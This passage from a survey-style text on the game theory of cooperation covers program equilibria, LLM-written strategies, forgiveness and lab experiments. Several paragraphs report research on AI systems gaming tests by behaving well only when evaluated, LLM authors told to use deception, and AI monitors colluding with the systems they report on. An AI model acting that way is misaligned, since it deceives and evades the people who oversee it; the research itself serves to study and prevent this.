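*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single round, and answered "no, not yet", because the setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may require impossibly long computations.

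### Where the size of the betrayal still matters

FairBot's rule doesn't refer to payoffs, so two FairBots would cooperate in game A, in game B, and in any other prisoner's dilemma, however large the temptation payoff T is. A player who replaces FairBot with a program that defects against the opposing FairBot gets P instead of R, because there will be no proof of cooperation for the opponent to find. The player can't get T, and R is larger than P in every prisoner's dilemma, so the replacement always leaves the player worse off.

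Severity still matters when choosing between FairBot and PrudentBot. In game B, PrudentBot would send an unconditional cooperator to jail for 20 years to save its owner a day in jail. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting such players by comparing them to a cold virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, yet nobody feels they owe it anything in return. This reasoning is reasonable for a virus, but much less so for an accomplice who trusts the other player.

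Severity matters again if the reader can make mistakes. Suppose Cinque's program predicts Tanya's move correctly with probability q and then copies its prediction. Her expected payoffs are the same as they were with a similar partner, so cooperating is the better choice when q is at least 1/(1 + K). This time Lewis would have to agree, because Tanya changes what Cinque's program reads when she changes her own program.

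### Language models as readers and authors

Until recently, programs were bad at analysing each other's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which the entries could inspect each other's code. Analysis went so badly that the top three programs ignored the code and moved at random. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made this kind of analysis practical, although they produce a judgement rather than a proof.

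In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well the models read code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated dilemma from a software library and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names, and 84 percent after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to classify.

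These scores are well above the 71 percent that game A requires, and newer models would probably do better. But nobody had written the strategies to mislead a reader, and a program may behave differently towards an unconditional cooperator than towards the program reading it.

In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs for both players. Each program received its opponent's code and then played ten rounds at the payoffs of game A. For each player, Kimi K2 could then look at the opponent's last program and write a new one, ten times in all. The researchers assigned each player one of three goals: to maximise its own score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times and repeated the experiment with a game about collecting coins on a grid.

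Authors with the deceptive goal tried to exploit their opponents most often, but didn't score much better than them. All three kinds of author generally did best against the cooperative kind, which lost only a moderate amount to the others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which the more successful kinds spread. In the dilemma, a population of cooperative authors was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, authors who simply maximised their score took over.

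This is weak evidence about single rounds. Programs could retaliate within each ten-round match, and their authors could retaliate through the next program they wrote. The programs relied on their opponents' code much less after the first attempt. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. Cooperation may therefore have come mostly from ordinary reciprocity.

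Glass used nine strategies written in plain English instead of code. Each strategy had to either share a sum of money equally with another strategy or keep it all. A language model read both texts and worked out what the first strategy would do with the second. The recipient makes no decision, but each pair of strategies met in both roles, and the two decisions together have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing cost the giver 0.68 units and gave the recipient 3.43, about five times as much. The highest score went to a strategy that shared exactly when the other would share with it. The strategy that always shared came second to last, and the one that always kept the money came last. Two other language models each gave the same answer as the first on at least 78 of the 81 decisions, so the ranking does not seem to depend on which model was used.

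### Whether the code on show is the code that runs

All of this assumes that Tanya cannot show Cinque one program and run another. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, consider the case where each player can always switch to a program that makes whatever move they like and that their opponent cannot tell apart from the original. They prove that the only outcomes of equilibria in which players don't randomise are then those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

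Occasional checks may be enough to prevent this. Suppose that Cinque's program cooperates unless a check shows that Tanya is running a program that defects, and that a check would catch her with probability d. If she cheats she gets P with probability d and T otherwise, so honesty is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

This is the grim-trigger threshold from the open-ended series, with the chance of detection replacing the chance of another round. The check has to catch half of all cheats in game A, but only 1 in 7,304 in game B. It must also resemble the real game. Duclaux and colleagues warn that a program that can tell test inputs from real ones can behave well on the tests and cheat everywhere else. A trusted third party that runs both programs would avoid this problem, but it would turn the game into one with a contract or a mediator.

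Most AI systems have no readable program to show. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that another system cannot interpret. They instead have a language model write each player's strategy as ordinary code and revise it in response to the opponent's code. The method worked on several coordination games and a foraging task, where players have less reason to betray each other than in the prisoner's dilemma.

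Duclaux and colleagues also studied what happens when players have partial information about each other's programs. In their simulations, each program received probabilities for which of eight programs it was facing. It cooperated if the combined probability of the programs it would cooperate with was above a set level, called its "caution". The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities removed.

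Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and information about how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5 the switch came at 0.14, and with caution at 1 it required complete transparency. The exact numbers depend on the eight programs and the payoffs used. Because there was only one set of payoffs, the results can't show how severity affects the threshold.

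Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as a danger. Developers may want one AI system to report on another, and if both systems do better by keeping quiet, their cooperation is collusion against the people who rely on the reports. Based on these results, developers could make collusion harder by limiting what the systems can learn about each other.

### Which equilibrium the players reach

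Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when players can fully read each other's programs. If Cinque submits a program that always defects, Tanya can do no better than to defect too. Lin and colleagues note that program games have a folk theorem, so a single round between programs allows as wide a range of equilibria as an endless series of rounds. There is also no best program, because, as Barasz and colleagues observe, for any program somebody could write another that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

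A small change in a program's rule can decide the outcome. Duclaux and colleagues studied a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to a certain length, and a reversed version that cooperates unless it finds such a proof that the other program will defect. If the length limit is high enough, two copies of the reversed version defect against each other, because Löb's theorem now supplies proofs of defection. This happens even though the reversed version cooperates by default and so sounds friendlier than FairBot.

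The researchers also settled an open question about how the two programs play against each other. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two must make opposite moves. The FairBot version never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it defects and its mirror image cooperates. Working largely through AI agents, the team wrote this proof and others in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

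There is some evidence that players would find the cooperative equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria with their eight programs and complete transparency: full cooperation, full defection, and a mixture in which both players cooperate 11 times in 18. They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread, and every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. When they used ten programs, 97.5 percent did.

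Glass gives a reason to expect this. In the sharing game, universal selfishness is also an equilibrium, but always keeping the money never earned more than a strategy that kept it selectively, and against some opponents it earned less. An author who thinks that any of the nine strategies might turn up should therefore not choose it. This argument depends on the list of opponents, because always defecting would do very well against a program that rewards unconditional defectors.

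### What reading costs

Searching every proof up to a useful length would take far too long. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their programs would do by proving theorems about them instead of running the searches. Lin and colleagues add that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, which follows from Rice's theorem in computer science. FairBot can still play despite this limit because it defects whenever it finds no proof, but it will then defect against some partners who would have cooperated.

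PrudentBot has a harder task, because it must often prove that another program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof of such a failure can be longer than any proof the search considers. How much longer is an open problem, and the outcomes of some of their matches depend on the answer.

Even when reading takes little computation, players have a reason to skip it. If Cinque submits FairBot, Tanya gets R whether she submits FairBot or an unconditional cooperator, but the unconditional cooperator doesn't have to run a search. Two FairBots are therefore no longer in equilibrium if searching lowers a player's payoff at all. If enough players skip the search, defectors can move in and exploit them. PrudentBot discourages this by betraying unconditional cooperators, but a player facing PrudentBot can still avoid the second search by submitting FairBot. CliqueBot doesn't have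 this problem, because a player who removes any part of it no longer has an exact copy, and comparing two texts takes almost no computation. Players who want to limit the computation spent on reading may therefore have to agree on the exact text of a program beforehand.

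## Which small defections to punish and which to forgive

Grim trigger and tit for tat respond to every defection, including small or accidental ones. Players who want to be more selective need to know what counts as a defection and which defections they can safely overlook.

### What counts as a defection

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, defines a defection as a change of action that raises the player's own payoff but lowers the group's total payoff. The total can be weighted so that some people's payoffs count more than others'.

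Suppose Ann and Bob share a kitchen and have agreed to wash up straight after meals. One night Ann leaves a pan, which saves her two minutes but takes Bob three minutes to deal with the next morning. She gains and the pair loses a minute overall, so she has defected. If leaving the pan lets her catch a train and saves her 20 minutes, the pair gains 17 minutes and she hasn't defected, although Bob is just as annoyed. But if Bob's time counts seven times as much as hers, his three minutes outweigh her 20, and she has defected. Turner doesn't specify which weights to use, and people who quarrel over petty offences often disagree about the weights.

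With equal weights, betraying a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma is a defection whenever 2R > T + S, the condition that many researchers add to the game. Retaliation is usually a defection too, so anyone who punished every defection in this sense would also have to punish people for retaliating. If Tanya betrays Cinque in game A and he then defects as well, his payoff rises from 0 to 1 while the total falls from 5 to 2. In one of Turner's examples, with payoffs of 8, 3, 1 and 0, only the retaliation is a defection, because betraying a cooperator raises the total from 6 to 8.

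A defection has no minimum size either. If Ann leaves a teaspoon in the sink, which saves her one second and adds two seconds to Bob's work, she has defected. Bob can use the definition to identify an offence, but he still has to decide whether to do anything about it.

### The case for punishing everything

The argument for zero tolerance is that an offence that goes unpunished will happen again. Suppose game A also allowed thefts smaller than a full defection, and Cinque overlooked any gain of up to θ points. A patient Tanya would take θ in every round, which over the series is worth

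θ + δθ + δ²θ + … = θ/(1 − δ)

With δ at 0.99, stealing 0.02 points a round is worth 2 points in total, as much as a full betrayal gains in one round. Cinque does even worse if he compares each theft with the previous one instead of with the original agreement. Tanya can then take 0.02 points more each time, and by round 100 she is taking the full 2 points.

This method is known as "salami tactics". *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the phrase to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have made his rivals abandon ever-larger parts of their party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, compares it to a child whose parents have said not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with feet in the water, then stands up, then wades about without going any deeper, and is soon swimming out of sight.

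Schelling thinks the tactic works because nobody can define a commitment in full detail, so there is always some threshold below which the commitment doesn't apply. For example, no country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. An opponent can therefore test the threshold with an intrusion that looks accidental, back down if the other side resists, and otherwise treat the intrusion as a precedent.

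Victims who want to limit their losses should set the threshold for forgiveness by the harm done to them, even though the punishment needed to deter an offence depends on what the offender gains. If Cinque decides in game B to overlook any betrayal that saves Tanya no more than a day, he overlooks all of them. With δ at 0.99, she would save an average of 100 days over the series, and he would serve an average of 730,400 extra days. If he instead overlooked only betrayals that added no more than a day to his own sentence, he would overlook none.

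Zero tolerance is a problem because punishment also hurts the victim. Suppose Cinque loses 0.03 points each time Tanya steals 0.02. If δ is 0.99, he loses 3 points by tolerating the thefts forever and almost 200 by ending cooperation. Once Tanya has stolen something, he would rather let it go, and she knows this. Grim trigger is still an equilibrium, but players who could talk would be tempted to agree to start over after a theft, and a player who expects this has little reason to fear the threat.

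Schelling suggests that a country that can't respond to every small offence can get a reputation for sometimes reacting unreasonably, which he likens to placing an occasional booby trap at random. Occasional retaliation can be enough to deter small thefts. Tanya loses at least R − P, or 2 points, in one round of retaliation, so she gains nothing on average by stealing 0.02 points if the theft has about a 1 in 100 chance of provoking it.

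### What one mistake does to strict retaliation

One reason to tolerate defections is that players make mistakes. In the table, both players use tit for tat in game A, but Tanya defects by mistake in rounds 2 and 5.

| Round | Tanya | Cinque | Tanya's points | Cinque's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects (mistake) | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
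| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | defects (mistake) | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |

The first mistake starts a feud in which the two players take turns defecting. A second mistake turns the feud into constant mutual defection, which lasts until one of them cooperates by mistake. In the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four cells of the payoff table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their average payoff as (R + P + S + T)/4, the same as if both had tossed coins. That average is 2.25 points a round in game A instead of 3, and ten years in jail per crime in game B instead of one day.

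A lower error rate delays the first feud but doesn't improve this average. This is why *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) found that tit for tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar) found that accidental errors also reduced people's cooperation with a partner who played strict tit for tat, and that generosity helped.

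### How much to forgive

Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity. A player who follows "generous tit for tat" always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability f after the partner defects. If f is too high, a partner can exploit the player. The same two plans that a partner could use against ordinary tit for tat determine how high f can safely be.

Tanya could defect once and then cooperate while Cinque retaliates. She gains T − R and then loses R − S with probability 1 − f. If she is very patient, this doesn't pay as long as f is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). Or she could defect every time, which earns her T whenever he forgives and P whenever he doesn't. That is no better than cooperating as long as f is at most (R − P)/(T − P). The highest safe rate of forgiveness is therefore

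f = the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P)

In game A the two fractions are 1/3 and 1/2, so Cinque can forgive a third of defections. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the rate for these payoffs as 25 percent, but the formula it quotes gives one third. In game B both fractions are 7,303/7,304, so he needs to punish only one defection in 7,304.

If Tanya is less patient, he has to forgive less often. The chance that another round follows and he retaliates in it, δ(1 − f), deters her only if it reaches the threshold for ordinary tit for tat. In game A with δ at 0.9, the highest safe rate of forgiveness falls to about 26 percent.

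In game B, Cinque can forgive all but 1 in 7,304 betrayals, even though each one puts him in prison for 20 years, because Tanya gains so little by testifying that a tiny risk of retaliation outweighs the gain. If each prisoner testifies by mistake at 1 percent of crimes, they serve an average of about 74 days per crime under generous tit for tat, compared with ten years under strict tit for tat. Nearly all of those 74 days come from the mistakes themselves. But punishing so rarely leaves no margin for error. If testifying really saved Tanya two days, the risk of retaliation would not deter her, and she would testify every time. Punishing 1 in 100 betrayals would be much safer. It would add an expected 73 days to her time in prison for each betrayal and would still end almost every accidental feud at once. None of this helps against a defection that ends the game, since the victim can't retaliate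 afterwards.

The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached a similar result by simulating a population in which more successful strategies spread. Strategies that almost always defected did well at first. Near-copies of tit for tat then replaced them, and were later replaced by a strategy that forgave about a third of defections. Sigmund said that players should be neither too tolerant nor too intolerant (Bass 1993, *Forgiveness Math*).

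Other strategies forgive by fixed rules. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The table compares four strategies in game A, where steady cooperation earns 3 points a round.

| Strategy | What follows one mistake between two copies | Most a patient partner can average by exploiting it |
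|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | endless alternating defections | 2.5 |
| Tit for two tats | immediate cooperation | 4 |
| Generous tit for tat (f = 1/3) | two retaliations on average, then cooperation | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | one round of mutual defection, then cooperation | 3 |

Tit for two tats recovers fastest, but it is open to salami tactics, since a partner can defect in every second round without ever facing retaliation. In game B, each such crime would add ten years to the victim's sentence and take half a day off the partner's. Generous tit for tat forgives at random, so nobody can plan around it. Schelling's booby traps are unpredictable in the same way, although he was arguing for toughness and Molander for generosity. Randomness suits both purposes because a partner who knows exactly which offences will go unpunished will commit them.

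Win-stay, lose-shift is sensitive to severity. A constant defector playing against it alternates between T and P, so the strategy deters constant defection only if (T + P)/2 is less than R. In game A, (T + P)/2 equals R, which makes defecting slightly better for anyone who values earlier payoffs more than later ones. In game B, the defector averages ten years per crime.

These rankings depend on how common mistakes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a tournament in which each move had a 10 percent chance of being altered. Tit for tat came sixth out of 21, behind tit for two tats and two versions of a program that estimates how responsive its opponent is. More forgiveness helps as mistakes become more common, but only up to a point. If half of all moves were mistakes, the partner's behaviour would be random and constant defection would be best.

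Mistakes alone don't favour forgiving strategies, because many unforgiving ones are also stable when players sometimes make mistakes. Dal Bó and Pujals (2012), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, therefore looked for strategies that can take over from a wide range of starting populations when players are patient and mistakes are rare, and found that these strategies forgive defections.

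Sometimes the offender can repair the damage. If Tanya knows that she testified by mistake, she can keep silent while Cinque retaliates, and the feud ends after one round. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) presents a rule with no random choices that corrects mistakes and still prevents repeated exploitation. The paper assumes that players sometimes make the wrong move but always see their payoffs correctly. If Cinque instead misreads her silence as testimony, neither of them knows there was a mistake. His retaliation seems unprovoked to her, so she sees nothing to atone for, and only generosity can end the feud.

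### Offences that are hard to see

Players often can't tell whether an offence has happened. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's sales. The price may be low because a member has secretly sold too much or because demand is weak. The firms deter cheating by starting a price war of limited length whenever the price falls below a set level.

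The same reasoning applies to any game in which a player responds to an unreliable alarm. Let p₁ be the chance of an alarm if a player defects and p₀ the chance of a false alarm if nobody does. If L is what a player loses once punishment starts, defecting doesn't pay as long as

T − R ≤ δL(p₁ − p₀)

Suppose that δ is 0.9, that false alarms occur in 5 percent of rounds, and that any alarm ends cooperation for good. L is then (R − P)/(1 − δ + δp₀), or about 13.8 points in game A. Without false alarms L would be 20. It is lower with them because a false alarm would eventually have ended cooperation anyway. To deter a betrayal in game A, the alarm must be at least 16 percentage points more likely after a defection than without one. In game B a difference of about 0.002 percentage points is enough.

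A small betrayal can be harder to deter than a large one because it may be harder to detect. Suppose a full betrayal in game A raises the chance of an alarm from 5 to 55 percent. The expected penalty is then 6.2 points, far more than the gain of 2. Now suppose a player can also steal a tenth as much, 0.2 points, and that this theft raises the chance of an alarm only from 5 to 5.5 percent. The expected penalty is then 0.06 points, so a selfish player will commit the theft but avoid the full betrayal. If the theft had raised the chance of an alarm by a tenth as much as the full betrayal does, it would have been just as easy to deter.

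Green and Porter's model shows a problem with forgiving honest mistakes. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so the firms know that every price war follows a false alarm. They have to fight it anyway, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. But the punishment doesn't have to be permanent. In the example with 5 percent false alarms, permanent punishment would end cooperation between two honest players after an average of 20 rounds. Shorter punishments preserve more cooperation, provided they are long enough to deter cheating.

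A player can also keep a record of alarms and act only on the total, which overlooks isolated incidents but still catches many persistent thieves. With the same rate of false alarms, an honest partner has about a 3 percent chance of setting off ten or more alarms in 100 rounds. If petty thefts double the rate to 10 percent a round, that chance rises to about 55 percent. But a partner with few alarms after 90 rounds can steal in the last ten with little risk.

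### Betrayals that come in degrees

Many real players choose how much to help rather than whether to help. In the continuous prisoner's dilemma, each player contributes an amount between 0 and 1. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) uses a version in which contributing an amount *a* lowers the giver's payoff by *a*² and raises the other player's by 2*a*. If both contribute 1, each gets a payoff of 1. The table shows what happens when one of them contributes less.

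| Reduction in contribution | Gain to the player | Harm to the partner | Net loss to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

All four reductions are defections by Turner's definition, but the smallest ones barely qualify. A cut a tenth as large does a hundredth as much damage to the pair, because the last bit of help burdens the giver almost as much as it benefits the receiver. This is a good reason to forgive small shortfalls by a partner who already contributes a lot, at least if the same person doesn't always fall short.

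Small cuts are also harder to deter by retaliating in kind. Suppose Cinque always contributes what Tanya contributed in the previous round. If she cuts her contribution by x for one round, she gains 2x − x² now and loses 2x in the next. She doesn't benefit overall if δ is at least 1 − x/2, which is 0.5 for a complete betrayal but 0.95 for a cut of a tenth. Matching can therefore deter large betrayals but fail to prevent small cuts that slowly lower contributions.

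But contributions don't fall all the way to zero. If both players contribute a, a further cut of x gains 2ax − x² and loses 2xδ, so no cut is worthwhile once a has fallen to δ. With δ at 0.9, contributions settle at 0.9, and each player gets 0.99 a round instead of 1. With δ at 0.5, they settle at 0.5 and each gets 0.75. Salami tactics do little damage here as long as the players are patient. This result depends on how the cost of contributing rises with the contribution. If the cost equaled the contribution, a player would gain half of what the partner lost from each cut, and a δ of 0.5 would be enough to deter cuts of any size.

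*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* tested forgiveness in a setting where players can revise their contributions at random times before a deadline and only the final contributions count. In simulations, limited retaliation did better against grim trigger as mistakes became more frequent.

In 1998, the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt studied the danger of "short-changing", or giving slightly less than one's partner. Their strategy, "raise the stakes", starts with a small contribution and gives more each time the partner matches it. They found that it could spread among players who gave nothing and that nobody could exploit it effectively. Starting small limits the damage from a bad partner. With the payoffs above, an opening contribution of 0.1 risks only 0.01 points, compared with 1 point for a full contribution. Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli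 replied in 1999 that if contributions can vary continuously, the strategy gradually evolves into defection. This decline takes many generations, so starting small can still be a reasonable way to test a new partner.

### Penalties that rise with repetition

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the lasting ones usually had graduated sanctions, which depended on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. A first offence often brought a surprisingly small fine, which showed offenders that others were watching without driving away someone who had slipped or had an emergency. Repeat offenders faced heavier penalties.

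Repeated defections matter partly because they are evidence that a partner is a cheat. Suppose one partner in ten is a cheat, and that cheats appear to defect in 20 percent of rounds while honest partners appear to do so in 5 percent, through mistakes. After one apparent defection, the chance that the partner is a cheat is 31 percent. After two in a row it is 64 percent, and after three it is 88 percent. It therefore makes sense to respond mildly to the first defection and harshly to the third, even if all three do the same harm.

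Gradual tit for tat, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, applies this idea to the two-player game. It answers the first defection with one defection, the second with two, and so on, and after each punishment it cooperates twice to restore cooperation. One version won tournaments against a selection of strong strategies, including tit for tat. But its count of past defections never resets, which is a problem in a long series with mistakes. If the partner defects by accident in 1 percent of rounds, 1,000 rounds bring about 10 mistakes and 55 rounds of punishment. In 10,000 rounds, 100 mistakes would bring 5,050 rounds of punishment, about half the series. If penalties rise with repetition, old offences therefore need to expire.

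Unlike Tanya and Cinque, the members of Ostrom's communities could also talk, set rules together and share the burden of enforcement. Her evidence therefore supports graduated sanctions within such a system more strongly than between two players who can punish only by defecting.

### Strangers with a record

Strangers who won't meet again can't retaliate against each other, but they may know something about each other's past. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) models a large population in which patient players meet at random and see a few of their partner's past moves against other people. A small share of the population follows fixed habits instead of choosing the best strategy.

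Whether cooperation can last depends on the relative size of greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). In game A, greed is larger, so selfish players would rather betray people with clean records than people with bad ones. Good behaviour therefore brings no protection. Heller and Mohlin prove that constant defection is the only stable outcome in this game.

When fear exceeds greed, as with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, cooperation can survive if players see at least two of a partner's past moves. Everyone cooperates with a partner who has no visible defections and defects against one who has two or more. Players only sometimes punish a single visible defection. In one example where players see two moves, a sixth of normal players punish a single defection.

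Neither punishing all single defections nor forgiving all of them would work. If partners could see two of a player's past moves and nobody punished single defections, a player could defect in 1 percent of meetings and show two defections to only one partner in 10,000. If everybody punished them under the same conditions, each punishment would put a defection on the punisher's own record. Every defection would then lead to about two more, and bad records would spread through the population.

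Game B is a borderline case because greed and fear both equal one day. Cooperation can be an equilibrium there, but Heller and Mohlin note that only defection is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no small group can do better by switching to something else. Game B is the easier game to cooperate in when the same two players keep meeting, but its low temptation isn't enough to make cooperation stable among strangers who see only past moves.

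If players can instead see what both sides did in past meetings, cooperation is possible exactly when the gain from betraying a cooperator is less than half the harm. Game B easily meets this condition, but game A doesn't because the gain is 2 and the harm is 3. For game A, Heller and Mohlin recommend showing players only how a partner treated people who cooperated. Cooperation is then possible in every prisoner's dilemma, because players can punish a defector without damaging their own record.

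## What people do when rounds are few or payoffs change

Experiments can show how well each argument describes real players, though not which choice is rational. Backward induction implies that players will defect in every round if they know which one is the last. If cooperation is worthwhile because the game may continue, people should cooperate more when they don't know which round is the last. If players are slightly imperfect or slightly unsure of each other, they should cooperate until close to a known end. The argument from similarity allows cooperation even in a single round.

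### Flood and Dresher's hundred rounds

The players in the 1950 experiment were Armen Alchian, an economist, and John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics department. Both knew they would play 100 rounds. Alchian nevertheless cooperated in 68 of them and Williams in 78. Both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14. In the other 26, Alchian betrayed Williams 18 times and Williams betrayed Alchian 8 times, perhaps because mutual cooperation paid Williams a cent a round and Alchian only half a cent.

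Constant defection describes this match poorly. But it was a single match between two colleagues who would still see each other at work after round 100. They also played the series only once, so neither could learn from experience how a partner behaves as the end approaches. Later experimenters had strangers play many series.

### Known and uncertain endings

People might cooperate more in a long series because its end is uncertain, or because it has more rounds. Dal Bó separated these explanations in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They played anonymously for points worth half a cent each and had a new partner in each series. In half of the sessions, somebody rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the series would continue. In the other half, the students knew the number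 of rounds in advance. A series with a 0.75 chance of continuing after each round lasts four rounds on average, so Dal Bó compared it with a series of exactly four. The table shows how many students cooperated, leaving out the first three series, when they were still learning.

| Round | Uncertain end (δ = 0.75) | Exactly four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 2 | 41% | 22% |
| 3 | 39% | 19% |
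| 4 | 35% | 11% |

At the start, the two kinds of series had the same expected length, but cooperation was already higher when the end was uncertain. By round 4 it was three times as high. The students did not seem to overestimate how long the die would keep a series going, since 93 percent of estimates in a separate test were correct or too low.

These results fit the case for an open future well and also give backward induction some support. When students knew there would be four rounds, they cooperated in the last one about as rarely as in single-round games, where the rate was 9 to 10 percent. Cooperation in four-round series also fell with experience, from 32 percent of all moves in the first series to 21 percent in the tenth. Yet a third of experienced students still cooperated in the first round, although backward induction implies that none should.

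Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, studied why people cooperate before the last round. They looked at players who move second in each round, after seeing the partner's move. If such a player returns cooperation in earlier rounds but always defects in a round known to be the last, the earlier cooperation must have been meant to influence the partner's future moves. Most of the cooperation they observed was of this kind.

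### How defection creeps back from the last round

If people defect in the last round, experienced players should learn to expect this and defect in the round before. Early experiments gave conflicting results. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that defection began earlier as players gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller found in 1993 that it began later.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one with over 200 students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 series, each with a new randomly chosen partner. All of a student's series had the same payoffs and the same known length, either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 points and mutual defection 39. With large betrayals, betraying a cooperator paid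 87 points (T), a gain of 36 over cooperating, and being betrayed paid 5 (S). With small betrayals, T was 63, a gain of 12, and S was 22.

To compare these games, the researchers adapted p*, the confidence a player needs in the partner before cooperation becomes the better plan. In the rescaled payoffs, where mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1, grim trigger earns H over H rounds against another grim trigger and −ℓ against a constant defector. Constant defection earns 1 + g and 0. Grim trigger is therefore the better of the two plans if the chance that the partner follows it is above

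ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

| Betrayals and rounds | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, series 1–15 | First-round cooperation, series 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, series 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Large, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Small, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Small, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Eight rounds with large betrayals require the same confidence as four rounds with small ones. About half of the students cooperated at the start of each series, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. This is evidence against the popular idea, which Nash put forward in 1950, that people cooperate in long series because they can't reason back through so many rounds. If that were the main reason, the eight-round series should have had more cooperation. A longer series seems to encourage cooperation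 mainly because players can gain more by cooperating.

In the eight-round series with small betrayals, the round in which cooperation most often broke down, excluding the first, moved one round earlier for every ten series played. Students had usually settled on a threshold strategy, which means cooperating until a chosen round, or until someone defects, and defecting from then on. The best reply to a partner who plans to defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, so when one student starts defecting earlier, partners have a reason to defect earlier still.

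Learning also raised cooperation in early rounds, which explains the earlier disagreement. At first, many players switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. In the new experiment, 60 percent of play in the first series fitted a threshold strategy, compared with 85 percent in the last. As players settled down, their unexplained early defections stopped, so average cooperation could rise even while cooperation in the final rounds fell. In Andreoni and Miller's ten-round series, first-round cooperation rose from 36 to 86 percent while last-round cooperation fell from 14 percent to zero.

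Thirty series were too few to show where this process ends, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated much longer experience. With eight rounds and small betrayals, over 80 percent of simulated players still cooperated in the first round after 1,000 series, though this share was still slowly declining. In the other three versions it soon fell below 10 percent. When the researchers gave the simulated students from the small-betrayal version the payoffs with large betrayals, their cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 series. Most of the difference in speed was therefore due to the size of the betrayal rather than to differences in how the groups learned.

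Players also lost little by their mistakes when betrayals were small. By the end of the eight-round sessions with small betrayals, the most profitable plan was to defect from round 5 or 6. Many students waited longer but earned only slightly less as a result. With large betrayals, constant defection was the most profitable plan from the first series to the last. The result for small betrayals resembles Radner's model of players who ignore small gains, and Embrey and colleagues see their results as support for it. They also cite experiments by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea, who concluded that backward induction has little influence on play when players can react to each other quickly. A quick reaction leaves a betrayer less time to profit, which in effect makes the betrayal smaller.

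### Players who refuse to defect first

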